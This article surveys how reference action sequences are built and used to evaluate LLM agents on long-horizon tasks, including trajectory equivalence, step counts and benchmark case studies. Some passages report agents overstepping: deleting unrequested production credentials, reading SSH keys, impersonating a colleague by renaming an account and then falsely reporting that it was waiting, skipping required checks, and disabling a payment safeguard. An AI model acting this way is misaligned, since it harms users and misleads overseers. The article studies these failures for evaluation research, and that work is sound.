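# Reference action sequences for evaluating LLM agents on long-horizon tasks

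## Trajectories, references and what they are used to decide

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by acting. It calls a tool, clicks a button, runs a command or writes to a customer, reads what comes back, and chooses the next action. The term has no agreed definition, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers and companies use it for quite different things. The loop of action and observation is what matters for evaluation, and Hartmann and Koller (2024) describe it formally in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*. The environment is in some state, such as the records in a database or the files on a disk. An action either changes that state or only fetches information. The agent then receives an observation, which usually shows only part of the state.

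A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and the observation that follows each one, from the start of a run to the end. Definitions differ on what else it includes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds the state between each observation and the next action. Anthropic, which also uses the words "transcript" and "trace", includes the model's reasoning. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) points out that a log of only tool calls and their parameters doesn't show whether the agent told the customer the truth. Messages to the user therefore have to be recorded as actions, with their full text.

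Outcome evaluation scores a run by its final answer or by the final state of the environment. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, calls task completion the predominant measure of agent performance but notes complaints that it gives little insight into failures. The measure is popular because a short script can query a database after the run and return the same verdict every time. Process-based evaluation scores the steps, whether or not it also scores the result. Two successful runs can therefore get different scores, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the purpose of process-based evaluation.

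A reference is whatever an evaluator compares a run with to judge whether its steps are right, wrong, wasteful or out of scope. It may be a complete action sequence (a reference trajectory), a written procedure, a number of steps, or a list of permitted actions.

### The refund example

A customer asks an online shop for a refund. The support agent must look up the order to find the amount, the refund policy to check whether the customer is entitled to the money, and the payment method to see where to send it. The agent can do these lookups in any order, but must finish all three before issuing the refund, and must issue the refund before sending a confirmation.

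Wang and colleagues describe a task by four components, and the refund fits them easily:

| Component | In the refund task |
|---|---|
| The required outcome | One refund of the right amount to the right account, and a confirmation sent |
| Conditions that must hold on the way | Three lookups before the refund, confirmation after it |
| The actions the agent may take | Read those three records, refund this order, write to this customer |
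| A budget | Say, twenty tool calls |

Outcome evaluation tests the first row, which is whether a trajectory reaches the required result. A valid trajectory must also break no requirement on the way.

### Four questions the end state leaves open

Very different trajectories can end in the same state, and a check of only that state gives them the same score. Evaluators want a reference to assess what the check misses: whether the run followed a required procedure, how much effort it wasted, at which step it went wrong, and whether it did more than the user asked.

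An agent can violate procedure and still reach the correct outcome. For example, it might issue a refund without looking at the refund policy, and the customer might happen to be entitled to it. The refund and the confirmation would both be correct, even though the agent never checked eligibility. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built almost exactly this case using a simulated support desk with a written procedure and a refund tool that, like a real payments interface, pays whether or not the agent has confirmed eligibility. Mohammadi copied correct runs and introduced a single fault into each copy. In 50 copies, the fault was a missing eligibility check. Half of those involved full-price refunds, and the final refund was exactly the required one. In the other half, the shop was entitled to a restocking fee, but the faulty run refunded the full order total. A test of the final refund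 therefore catches the skipped check only when skipping it changed the amount. Cao and colleagues call a run that passes such a test despite violating procedure a corrupt success.

A run can reach the correct outcome and still break procedure, even when nobody has planted the fault. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working as an airline's support agent, cancelled two conflicting bookings for a customer with seven reservations. The benchmark, τ²-bench, compares the final database and the agent's final communication with the correct ones, and it gave the run full marks. However, the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call four times, which its instructions forbade. AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, also marked the run down because the agent did not read the reservations again after cancelling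 them. This second complaint is weaker, because the extra reading comes from a plan that a language model predicted for the task, and a run without it may be valid. A reference used to judge whether a run broke procedure therefore needs an identifiable source for each rule.

A wasteful run may break no rules. An agent that looks up the same order four times before refunding it still passes the end-state check. Cao and colleagues note that a success after 20 turns scores the same as one after 3. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally took irrelevant actions, sometimes for over 50 steps, in runs that completed every part of the task.

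To measure this, an evaluator needs to know how many steps the task should take. Research on robot navigation uses the length of the shortest path. Its standard score for a single run, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, is *S* × *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*), where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path and *p* is the length of the path the agent took. The refund needs five actions, so a successful run of eight would score 5/8, or 0.625. *DetourBench* (2026) finds the true minimum by searching every reachable state of its environments. Where that is impractical, people can do the tasks to provide a reference. For *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had human annotators carry out ride-hailing tasks and took the median number of tool calls and conversational turns.

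An extra action may not be a wasted one. An agent that compares travel times to several pickup points makes more calls than an agent that guesses, and is more likely to respect what the customer wanted. Han and colleagues fitted their efficiency score to human judgments of which of two successful runs was more efficient. On new tasks, the score agreed with people 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in turns. When the runs differed only in tool calls, the score did no better than chance, and the human judges also agreed with each other least. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports much stronger evidence of waste. In 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of research questions, 68% of tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. But those models were fairly small, and a call that later proved removable may have been sensible to try at the time.

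When a run fails, the end-state check reports the failure but not the step that caused it. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at the start, every later action is correct for that order, and the mistake becomes visible only when the agent refunds the wrong amount. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. They warn that later steps often look worse than this one, because a single plausible but wrong argument can cause a series of error messages and retries. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, under which a step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. More than one step can pass this test, and the convention is to blame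 the earliest.

A fault can occur long before the failure it causes becomes visible. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and estimated that the median fault originated 18% of the way through the run, with a median gap of 67% of the run between origin and visible failure. These estimates call for some caution because the annotator was itself an LLM, Claude. Human labels were available for 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude placed the origin earlier than the step the human labellers had called decisive. The two sets of labels may both be correct, because Claude's mark the first departure that led to the failure, while the human ones mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. Anyone writing a reference for where a fault originates has to choose between those definitions before looking at any run.

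An agent can also complete its task but take actions it wasn't asked to take. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a request to tidy a directory of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup holding the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials, but a check that the trash is gone passes them all. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

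A stricter end-state check that compares every file before and after the run would catch the deletion, but only if the evaluator had first written down which changes the user had authorised, and that list is already a reference. The check could also miss unauthorised reading of sensitive files, such as the shell history or the directory of SSH keys, which Qu and colleagues count as overstepping, because reading a file may not change anything the comparison covers. It would also miss a forbidden change that the agent reverses before finishing.

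Agents can also overstep in runs that fail. Wang and colleagues describe one in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, clone it and start a server. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check for the repository and the server records the failure, but the score doesn't reflect the renamed account, which stays in the company's directory.

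### What counts as long-horizon

A refund takes five actions, and a person can read such a run in a minute. Benchmark builders use "long-horizon" loosely, but most of the tasks they now call by that name are far longer. At the low end, *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) applies the term to Toolathlon, whose tool-use tasks take about 13.5 tool calls per run. Runs on the synthetic tasks in *Interlock* (2026) average 42.1 tool calls. People need an average of 67.5 steps for a task in *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five desktop and mobile operating systems. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of people working in desktop applications. The median recording has 121 steps, and 83 items in the benchmark have 200 or more. Agents average roughly 239 rounds of interaction and 9.8 million tokens within a 90-minute limit on the terminal tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*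 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318.4 steps per task on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

These numbers are not directly comparable. Some count tool calls and others clicks and keystrokes, and some come from people while others come from agents that may have been struggling. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. Step counts are also a poor guide to effort. In *OS-Omni*, people took the fewest steps on the Android tasks, 45.6 on average, but those tasks still lasted longer than the macOS tasks, which took 89.4. Wang and colleagues therefore set no threshold. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. As a rule of thumb, a long-horizon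 task takes dozens to hundreds of dependent actions, which covers everything above except Toolathlon.

On longer tasks, the outcome score is less informative and reading the runs takes more work. Li and colleagues observe that under outcome-only grading, a run that completes most of the work and fails at the end can score the same as one that fails at the beginning. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, an ICML keynote abstract, describes the transcripts of long evaluations as too large for consistent expert review. This is why a reference that a program can apply to every run is appealing.

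Hartmann and Koller point out that comparing a run with a reference sequence assumes that only one sequence is correct, but most tasks can be solved in several ways. For a long task, nobody can list them all. An evaluator who compares runs with a single recorded sequence will reject other valid trajectories (false rejections). Loosening the comparison until all valid trajectories pass risks accepting faulty ones too (false acceptances).

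## Why one task has many correct action sequences

The refund task has at least six correct action sequences because its three lookups can come in any order, so recording one correct run captures only one of them. Agents also choose between tools, take larger or smaller steps, double-check their work, search for things and fix mistakes. Most of these choices multiply the number of correct sequences.

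### Steps whose order does not matter

Two actions commute in a given state if the agent can take them in either order and reach the same state both ways. Looking up the order and looking up the payment method commute because neither changes anything. Two writes can also commute if they change different records. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) gives writing to the same memory location as an example of actions that may interfere with each other.

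Whether two actions commute can depend on the state. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay out at most $500 a day. Two $200 refunds commute if the agent has paid out nothing yet, but once it has paid out $300, only the first refund it tries will go through. Checking every state separately takes a lot of computation, so programs that verify software often use a stricter rule. In *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015), two actions are independent only if they commute in every state the program can reach. This rule never allows a swap that changes the result, although it also excludes some swaps that would be harmless.

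To judge whether two agent actions commute, an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the state. The refund tool in Mohammadi's support desk pays without an eligibility check, and reading the policy changes no record. If only the database counts, reading the policy and paying the refund commute, so the agent may pay first and check eligibility afterwards. Only the written procedure requires the check to come first, so the evaluator has to add that rule. The agent still has to look up the order before paying, because it can't enter the right amount until it has seen the order.

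The resulting rules describe a partial order, which is a set of steps in which only some pairs must come in a fixed order. The refund task has four rules: each of the three lookups comes before the refund, and the refund comes before the confirmation. A linear extension is a complete order of all the steps that obeys every rule. The refund task has 3! = 6 linear extensions, because the three lookups can come in any order, followed by the refund and then the confirmation.

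Verification researchers treat all the linear extensions as a single object, called a Mazurkiewicz trace (unrelated to "trace" meaning an agent's log). It contains every sequence reachable from a given run by repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions. An evaluator can similarly test a run against the four rules without listing the six sequences. This avoids much more work when a task has more steps that can be done in any order. *ALRM* (2026), which tests language models on controlling a robot arm, includes the instruction to move all objects to the basket, and any order is correct. Ten objects would give 3,628,800 possible orders and no ordering rules to check.

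### Tools, step sizes and optional checks

Two tools often do the same job. If the agent can find the payment method in either the order system or the customer's profile, each of the six orderings has two versions, making 12 correct sequences.

Interchangeable tools may also differ in how much they do at once. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that click and type, agents that call an application's programming interface, and agents that write code. One of these agents, OS-Copilot, edits PowerPoint files by generating a script. A keyboard shortcut might replace five clicks and a script fifty, so a reference that lists clicks has no step that matches the script's single action.

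Step size is a problem even when every agent uses the same tools, because many models can send several tool calls in one step. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tool-using agents that also handle images, treats order-independent calls within a step as an unordered set. If the refund agent can group its three lookups, there are 13 possible arrangements instead of six: six with one lookup per step, six with two lookups in one step and one in another, and one with all three in the same step.

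An agent may also add an optional step, such as reopening the order after paying the refund to check that it went through. It can do this before the confirmation, after the confirmation or not at all, and all three are correct. If the agent makes one lookup at a time, this raises the number of correct sequences from 12 to 36.

### Exploration, recovery and changing environments

When an agent doesn't know where an object is, it has to search, and it may have several reasonable places to start. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ten successful runs of Qwen3.8-27B in a text-based household, where the task was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to the first countertop. Ma and colleagues merged identical states across the runs, which reduced 60 actions to 11 states and 14 distinct transitions. The rate at which two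 runs in the same state chose the same action was 0.44 at the start, 0.60 after looking around and 0.80 at the first countertop. All ten runs then reached the second countertop and took the same actions from there on.

This merging works only if a state includes what the agent has learned. Suppose one agent has opened a drawer and found it empty, and another hasn't opened it. The kitchen is otherwise the same for both, but only the second agent has a reason to open the drawer. A single reference path can't account for such differences, and *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluators for penalising legitimate exploration in this way.

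Recovery from errors adds further sequences. An agent that mistypes an order number, gets an error message and tries again still follows a valid sequence if it stays within its budget. Since a harmless slip can happen at almost any step, only the budget limits the number of valid trajectories. *AD-Bench* (2026), a set of 225 advertising-analytics requests, uses two scores. One gives credit for a correct answer even when the agent took another route or corrected itself on the way. The other gives credit only to runs that reproduce the steps of an expert's shortest solution without any tool, parameter or instruction-following error, so a run that recovers from a mistake can fail it.

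An action sequence can be invalid even if the agent corrects its mistake. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and then takes the money back, the account balances end up correct, but the agent has still made an unauthorized payment.

The environment can also change between runs, requiring different actions. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that its wording and the order in which it gives information differ between runs even when the request is the same. For example, the agent needs to ask for the order number if the customer waits to be asked, but not if the customer gives it in the first message. A recording of either conversation would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

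### Three refunds

The number of correct sequences becomes large when the agent has several refunds to make. If it serves three customers one after another, it can make each refund in 36 ways and the customers can come in six different orders, which gives 36³ × 6 = 279,936 sequences.

The agent may also switch between customers, for example by doing all the lookups first. If the five steps of each refund have a fixed order, the three refunds can be interleaved in 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 ways. There are 15! arrangements of the fifteen steps, and dividing by 5! once for each refund leaves only those that keep its steps in order.

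| What the agent may vary | Correct sequences |
|---|---|
| Order of the three lookups | 3! = 6 |
| Also the tool for one lookup | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Also a later check, absent or in either of two places | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Three customers in any order, one after another | 36³ × 6 = 279,936 |
| Three refunds interleaved, each with five steps in a fixed order | 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 |
| Three refunds interleaved, each in any of its 36 forms | about 378 billion |

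These counts assume that actions for different customers can be reordered without affecting the result, and the $500 limit would break that assumption. They also leave out exploration and recovery. But they cover only fifteen to eighteen actions, whereas the median recording in *AgentHorizon* has 121. Nobody could list every valid sequence by hand, so some evaluators store them compactly in an automaton or a tree.

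### What "the same result" means

All these counts assume that the sequences lead to the same result, which can mean several things. The narrowest meaning is an equal end state, where the shop's records are the same after both runs. An evaluator might also require equal side effects, such as the payments and notifications that reached the outside world. Other possible requirements are that the agent disclosed the same information in both runs, or that both runs carried the same risk while under way.

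The runs fall into different groups depending on which meaning is used. The table compares four runs with the plain five-step refund. "End state" covers only the order, the balance and the shop's settings after the run.

| Run | End state | Side effects | Information disclosed | Risk on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before the order | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Pays twice, then reverses one payment | Same | Different | Same | Different |
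| Puts the full card number in the confirmation | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Switches off the duplicate-payment check, pays, and switches it on again | Same | Same | Same | Different |

An evaluator who compares end states puts all four runs in one group with the plain refund. Comparing side effects removes the double payment from that group, and comparing disclosures removes only the run that leaked the card number. Comparing risk removes the double payment and the run that disabled the check, because a crash halfway through either would leave the customer overpaid or the shop unprotected. Lassiter and Bent also note that different action sequences fail in different ways if something interrupts the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that varying sequences make it harder to audit whether an agent complies with its rules.

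Even a single benchmark may define correctness in several ways. Bouchard and Chauhan report that τ²-bench grades its three domains differently. All airline tasks require the correct final database, and six of the 50 also require the agent to communicate particular information. Telecom tasks use programmed tests of the final state, and 20 of the 114 also require particular tool calls, in any order. Retail tasks require the correct database, and in 40 of the 114 a language model also checks the agent's behavior against statements of how it should have behaved.

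The communication check looks for a required phrase anywhere in the agent's messages. It would fail an agent that didn't mention the refund amount, but it would pass one that gave the amount along with the full card number.

### Equivalence by bisimulation and by a model's judgement

Researchers have tried to let a program decide when two runs are equivalent. One approach starts from bisimulation, in which two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. This suits the refund well because an agent that has read both the order and the policy has the same work left whichever it read first, so the two sequences end in equivalent states.

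Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapt the idea to runs for which no reward is available. They replace the difference in reward with a disagreement score *d* between two actions. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. GPT-4.1 assigns these labels. For two runs that start from the same state, the total disagreement is

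*D* = *d*₀ + γ*d*₁ + γ²*d*₂ + …

where *d*ₜ compares the two actions at step *t*, and γ, set to 0.8, makes later steps count less. Recursive Semantic Divergence is the average of *D* over pairs of runs, which a neural network learns to estimate.

The adaptation loses the property that made bisimulation attractive. Abichandani and colleagues describe one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Both end with the same confirmation. Their method labels the first two pairs of actions as contradictions and the last pair as equivalent, so *D* = 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.44 for three steps. This happens partly because the method compares the actions at the same step number, even when the runs are making different decisions at that point. It also defines a state as the full history of the interaction, so two runs that diverge can never return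 to the same state.

Calls to interchangeable tools also count as contradictions. In a check of GPT-4.1's labels, all 695 pairs of calls to different tools were labeled that way. The labels seem reliable for what they measure, since they matched manual annotation on 29 of 30 pairs. The score is useful for measuring how predictably an agent behaves, which is what Abichandani and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't show whether two different runs are both correct.

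Bouchard and Chauhan instead have a language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, judge whether two complete transcripts reach the same net result for the task. They tell this judge to ignore the order of tool calls, repeated attempts, harmless extra lookups and differences in wording. The Trajectory Equivalence Rate is the share of repeated runs that the judge considers equivalent to a given run of the same task.

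They tested the judge on 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs in which at least one run had reached the correct database state. Two runs counted as truly equivalent if both had reached it. The judge recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs, and 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were. The test leaves out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check can't show whether they failed in the same way. It also doesn't check whether the agents' final answers agree.

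This method would treat the hotel-first and flight-first runs as equivalent. But when the agent makes a change and later reverses it, the judge is instructed to count only the end result, so the refund that paid twice would also count as equivalent to the plain one. The Trajectory Equivalence Rate is therefore close to the end-state meaning of "the same result", though it also gives some weight to what the agent tells the customer. An evaluator who cares about side effects or risk needs to ask the judge a different question.

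### How much real runs diverge

Agents can take different action sequences on the same task even when nothing changes between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every issue. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical.

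Repeated runs of the same model on the same task diverge even at temperature 0, though later than at higher temperatures. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two agent programs, the median pair of runs split at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median split was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and at token 32 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness to floating-point rounding, parallel computation, hardware differences and how servers group requests. Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text.

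A small difference in wording between two runs can lead to different actions. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model planned to search for the class in one and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it guessed which file held the class and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory. The first run failed because the model inserted the new method in the wrong place, and the second succeeded. The model had guessed the right file, so the narrow search was not itself a mistake, and one pair of runs can't show that the broader search caused the success.

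*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines whether agents' whole tool calls vary more in the tools chosen or in the arguments passed to them. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all variation came from the models.

Yagubyan compared tool order between runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan measured the share of values that two runs had in common at the same step, which averaged 0.69. Arguments varied most on deliberately vague requests, where agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others.

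Arguments therefore varied more than tools, but the size of the gap depends partly on the measures. If two runs call different tools at the same step, Yagubyan's argument score for that step is zero, so a difference in tool order lowers both scores. The gap also depends on how the tools are designed. If the refund agent has a separate tool for each lookup, swapping two neighbouring lookups counts as two replacements in a list of five tool names, and the similarity of tool order falls to 0.6. If it has one general lookup tool, the same swap changes only the arguments. Ma and colleagues found this contrast between their benchmarks. In the text-based household, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of steps, and only its argument showed where the agent went. In AppWorld, where agents used between 173 and 227 different functions, the names alone distinguished most decisions.

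Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. This is less striking because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

### Divergence and error

When a task has 36 valid trajectories, two runs can differ and both be correct. Bouchard and Chauhan's data contain 1,219 pairs of τ²-bench runs in which both runs succeeded. Their judge rated 95% of these pairs equivalent in outcome, but the similarity between the two action sequences in a pair averaged only 0.74 on a measure like Yagubyan's.

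Models tend to fail more often on tasks where their action sequences vary more between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where it used at most two sequences and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Yagubyan reports a similar gap for tool order, with 90.2% of runs correct where the order was most stable and 61.2% correct elsewhere. Variation in arguments did not predict failure.

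Hard questions produce both more wrong answers and more varied searches, which explains much of the association between divergence and errors without divergence causing the errors. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association weakened for most models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right on most questions anyway. Models were often right even in Mehta's most varied group. Yagubyan's scoring required particular tools for each task, so a run that solved the task with a different tool could have counted as a failure.

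Runs can agree with each other and still be wrong, as when an agent skips a required eligibility check every time. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it used at most two different action sequences across runs. Ma and colleagues found high agreement on some online-shopping tasks that the agent never completed, possibly because nearly every run follows the same pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying. Abichandani and colleagues trained models to diverge less between runs, which usually improved the results. But on one τ²-bench task, Qwen2.5-7B's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 after the training, and its results varied less because it failed more consistently.

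## Building a reference by demonstration, specification or search

Nobody can list billions of valid sequences, so an evaluator needs another way to get a reference. People can carry out the task and record what they did, a program can generate sequences from a written description of the workflow, or a search through the environment can find the shortest sequence that succeeds.

### Recording people

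*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) provides a human solution for each of the 369 tasks in the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Most tasks came with a source, such as a forum answer explaining how to change a browser setting. Two computer science graduate students translated these sources into clicks and keystrokes, and worked out the steps themselves where a source was missing or ambiguous. They checked each other's solutions and performed every one in OSWorld's virtual machine to confirm that it passed the official test.

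A sequence that passes the test proves that the task is solvable, but other sequences may also solve it, possibly in fewer steps. Abhyankar and colleagues aimed for the fewest steps a person would think of, and they acknowledge that an agent may need fewer.

People and agents also tend to use different actions. Outside the operating-system tasks, the students avoided scripts unless the source used one, because a typical user wouldn't write a script to edit a spreadsheet. An agent might write one. In one run from *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks on the live internet, GPT-5.4 had to fill a spreadsheet with details of ten knee surgeons. It encoded the whole table as a string inside a Python command and pasted it in one go.

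Agents can also take several actions from one screenshot, such as clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each solution. One lists single actions, and the other groups actions that need no new screenshot in between. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc average 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups, since the cells stay where they are. For tasks in the Chrome browser, the average falls only from 5.8 to 4.3. Evaluators should compare an agent's model calls with the number of groups, and its clicks and keystrokes with the number of single actions.

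Recording software saves people from writing down their steps, but the recordings need a lot of processing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 recorded computer tasks for *OPENCUA* and report that a typical one can contain thousands of mouse and keyboard events. Their rules keep only the start and end of each mouse movement, merge scrolling in one direction, and join consecutive key presses into text, which leaves an average of 18.6 steps per task. They pair each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a later one might show the pointer already on the right button.

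The project kept the mistakes people made in these recordings so that models trained on them could learn to recover from errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then marked the wrong and redundant steps. An evaluator would have to remove the mistakes before using such a recording as a reference.

### Human step counts

Some evaluators use only the length of the human solution. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, collected 300 tasks on 136 live websites and counted the steps a human annotator needed for each. For every task an agent completed, they divided the agent's step count by the human's, and they averaged these ratios for each agent. OpenAI's Operator averaged 2.6, and the other agents averaged about 1.0.

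Four of the five agents with ratios near 1 completed only 28% to 31% of the tasks, against Operator's 61%, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that an agent is better. The average covers only completed tasks, and Operator's average may include harder tasks that the others failed. Xue and colleagues also found that Operator explored websites extensively, while the others tended to commit to one route and get stuck.

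Abhyankar and colleagues give no credit for failed tasks and add a penalty for the steps spent on them. Their Weighted Efficiency Score is

WES = (1/*n*) Σ *r* × (*h*/*a*) × (1 − *f*/*S*)

where *n* is the number of tasks, *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *h* and *a* are the human's and the agent's step counts, *f* is the average number of steps in failed runs and *S* is the maximum allowed. The best of 16 agents, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks. It scored 15.6% against the single-action solutions and 9.6% against the grouped ones.

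Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But these figures come from dividing 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they mix extra steps in successful runs with steps in failed ones. If an agent completed 41.4% of the tasks in exactly as many steps as a person, and used 62% of its step allowance on the average failed task, it would score 15.7%. The same division would then suggest that it took 2.6 times as many steps as necessary.

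### Errors in annotated solutions

Solutions to tasks on real websites go out of date. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks with recorded solutions, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated solution.

Other annotations are wrong from the start. *ProRAC* (2025) found mistakes in ActionReasoningBench, which includes questions about whether an agent could carry out a sequence of actions. Some sequences are labeled executable even though they contain an impossible step, such as a hoist putting down a crate that it isn't holding.

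Running a sequence catches impossible steps but misses other faults. For *AsyncTool* (2026), human annotators corrected tool-call sequences drafted by language models, some of which skipped a required earlier call. Even after every sequence ran without errors, the annotators had to remove parts that didn't match the task and correct the order of some calls. They ended up with 358 tasks.

An annotation can also be incomplete. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark based on videos of people, includes annotations of what the person will do next. An audit found 32 faulty samples, and in 13 of them the annotators had left out another plausible next action. An agent that chose the missing action would be falsely rejected.

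Errors in a reference solution can also affect outcome evaluation. Each τ²-bench task has a list of "golden actions", and the benchmark can compare the agent's final database with the one those actions produce. If the golden actions refund the wrong amount, an agent that refunds the right amount fails. *Veritas* (2026) derived alternative solutions from the golden actions of 146 airline and banking tasks, and found that the check did not reject any equivalent solution. This is good evidence that the check accepts other routes to the same result, but this test can't reveal a mistake in the golden actions, because the alternatives would contain the same mistake.

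### Generating sequences from a specification

An evaluator who knows the procedure can write it down once and have a program produce the sequences. *Traxgen*, a Python package, does this for workflows such as booking a train or requesting time off. The evaluator lists every tool call the workflow might need, marks groups of calls that can come in any order, and adds conditions for skipping a call, changing its parameters or ending early. The program then applies the workflow to a set of customer records. For the refund, the evaluator would list five calls and group the three lookups, and the program would generate all six orders for each customer.

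Generating reference sequences from a specification is fast once the specification exists. *Traxgen* reports median speedups of over 17,000 times over using language models, and better accuracy than any model it tested. But the models also received a written workflow, so the comparison leaves out the time needed to write one.

Writing the specification can be difficult even for a short task. Suppose the refund policy depends on the product, so the agent has to read the order before the policy, but it can look up the payment method at any point before paying the refund. Three sequences of the lookups are correct. If the specification puts the lookups into groups that run one after another, with any sequence allowed within a group, it can permit only one, two or six sequences. The author therefore has to either leave out a valid sequence or allow an invalid one.

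An author can also require more than the task does. The documentation's example workflow handles requests to suspend an employee's account. The agent asks for the type of suspension and the reason, in either order, before checking the account's status. If the account is already suspended, it tells the employee and stops. An agent that checked the status first could skip both questions in that case, but the program would never generate that sequence. Anyone using the generated sequences as a reference would need to know whether the company has a reason for asking first or the author just wrote down the usual order.

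Language models can help write specifications, but they need an environment to test them in. Ouajdi, Giannuzzo and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-first synthetic tool-use trace generation for LLM agents*, start from executable workflow templates. They warn that an invented user request may sound plausible even though no valid tool sequence can fulfil it or the data it needs is unavailable.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) use templates on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. A formal model of each site specifies what every action does and what the agent can see afterwards. To build each site, they recorded typical workflows on a real website, had Claude Opus 4.6 turn the recordings into a specification and then a working site, and reviewed each stage by hand. The ten sites have 229 types of action and 105 task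 templates. Each template includes a solution plan, and a program fills in the details for each task. Chung and colleagues replayed every generated solution in a browser and inspected early agent runs for ambiguous tasks and faulty checks.

One of the generated solutions that Chung and colleagues present takes more actions than it needs to, although they describe the solutions as optimal, though not unique. The task is to find which of several similar emails from Priya Patel mentions "ProjectAlpha006" and star that email. The generated solution searches for the sender, opens and closes two wrong emails, opens the right one and stars it, which takes seven actions. UI-TARS, a small web agent, took three actions: it searched for "ProjectAlpha006", starred the right email and opened the folder of starred emails.

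Chung and colleagues say that UI-TARS acted without enough information. But searching for the code is a sensible way to find the email, and their own measure of how much information an agent has gathered gives credit for such searches. The solution is optimal only for an agent that has to open the wrong emails first.

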